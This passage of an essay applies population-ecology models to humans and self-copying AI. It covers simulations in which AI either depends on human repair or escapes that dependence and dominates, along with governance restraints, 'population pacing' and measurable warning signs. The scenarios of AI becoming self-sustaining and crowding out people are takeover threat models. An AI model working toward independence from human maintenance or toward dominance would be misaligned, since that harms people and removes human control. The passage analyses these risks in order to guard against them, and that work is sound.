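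Mistakes by people lower every figure in the table. If people favour the right copies only 90% of the time, the first row falls from 50% to 38%. The value of h can rise if AI developers or the systems themselves invest in self-repair, or if the AI population grows until a fixed number of human repairers has too little time for each copy. Checking which systems deserve repair takes effort, and people who skip it still share the benefits. Selection among people can therefore eliminate the checking, and the service to people disappears with it.

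The model gives a very different result if AI cannot repair itself. As people decline, so does the repair that AI needs, and the next failures shrink the AI population. The harm then eases, people recover, and AI grows again. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, people never disappear for good in this case, so Butler was right about machines that depend entirely on people.

### A race that people won 52% of the time

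Lo and Zhao also simulated a case in which AI can repair itself and people's capacity for repair grows with their numbers. If people become more numerous, AI gains more by serving them, which helps them multiply further. If they decline, AI gains less by serving them and the decline speeds up.

All 1,000 runs of the model started from the same point, with a failure in one AI generation in ten on average, and differed only in when the failures occurred. In 52% of the runs, the share of AI activity that serves people passed the required 32% within ten human generations, and the human population then grew without limit.

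In one run that people won, five failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI, and the share passed 32% in the fourth generation. In a run that people lost, there was only one early failure. AI multiplied quickly, and its harmful activity outweighed people's growth before the share could rise far enough.

Nobody has measured the quantities in the model, so the 52% is not a forecast. In a separate exercise, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from wide ranges. The share of service was high enough for people in only 2.4% of them, even when AI did not repair itself. When people also gave a reward in normal times, worth 20% of a copy's earnings, the figure rose to 36%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, but they suggest that steady rewards help people more than repair alone.

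The simulation tests dependence rather than competitive exclusion. Neither population has a carrying capacity, so both can grow forever without running short of land or power. The human population declines only because AI activity that does not serve people lowers its growth rate.

However, a similar condition appears if the influence of AI has an upper limit. People then survive even an AI population that does nothing for them, provided the harm at that limit is smaller than their growth rate. The invasion criterion is the same kind of comparison, between the total harm from a population at its ceiling and the invader's room to grow. A fuller model would need both the dependence and a shared limit, since helpful AI could still use land that people need.

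### A model of mutual benefit

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) assumes that each side supplies something the other needs. People provide data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI provides prediction, search and physical help. The model also includes conflict, which harms the relationship, and governance, which restrains AI development.

Chakraborty proves that the two sides settle into a single stable equilibrium if governance and other restraints are strong enough compared with the mutual benefit. Restraints are needed because each side's growth speeds up the other's, and without them both would grow without limit. Similarly, when both coefficients in the competition equations are negative, the two populations settle only if the product of α12 and α21 is below 1.

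The simulations follow average human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict from 1,225 starting points, which combine 35 levels of AI development with 35 levels of governance. Of these, 52.5% end in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7% in a state that benefits neither side much. The initial level of AI development matters most, and high levels lead to domination. Chakraborty's 52.5% is close to Lo and Zhao's 52% by coincidence. It is the share of an evenly spaced grid, and a grid that included more advanced initial AI would give a lower share.

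The simulations also show that the proof does not cover every case that interests Chakraborty. If the proof's condition held, all 1,225 starting points would lead to the same equilibrium. They lead to three different outcomes, so the starting point matters, as it does in founder control.

Without governance, AI dominated in the model, and an index of coexistence fell from 0.99 to 0.32. Excessive governance scored almost as low, at 0.35, because it held back the AI development that would have helped people. Chakraborty presents these results as illustrations, and the model has no units that would let anyone say how much governance is enough.

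### Which measurements would show a change of regime

Besides the risk indicators of Geist and colleagues, the analysis above suggests several quantities to measure for people and self-copying AI.

The most important quantity to measure is the human work needed to keep AI running, because AI cannot exclude people while it would stop without them. Companies could record the share of failures that AI systems repair without human help and the hours of human work needed per thousand chips, including work in the factories that make the parts. If those hours fell towards zero, AI would move from depending on people to competing with them.

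A fall in human work would be less dangerous if self-copying AI could not spread without permission. Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers would run gradually larger groups of agents in controlled conditions, measure how a group's abilities grow with its size, and estimate the critical size above which it would multiply. Developers would repeat the tests for each new generation of models, because better models may have a lower critical size.

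The cost of replacing a day of human work with AI is the hourly price of a chip multiplied by the hours needed. If, for most kinds of work, this fell below the cost of a day's food and housing, wages would no longer cover them, and people without property would need support from those who had it. That would be a sign of competition even if the human population were still growing.

Once AI could run without people, the line between coexistence and exclusion would depend on the ratio of α12K2 to K1. Data centres' share of electricity is a rough proxy for this ratio, and the IEA's projection implies that they will use a little under 3% of the world's supply in 2030. A rising share does no harm as long as total supply grows fast enough that the amount left for people also grows. The warning sign would be a lasting fall in the total amount of power, cropland or water left for people while AI's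 use kept rising.

More efficient AI would not prevent that fall if companies used the savings to run more copies.
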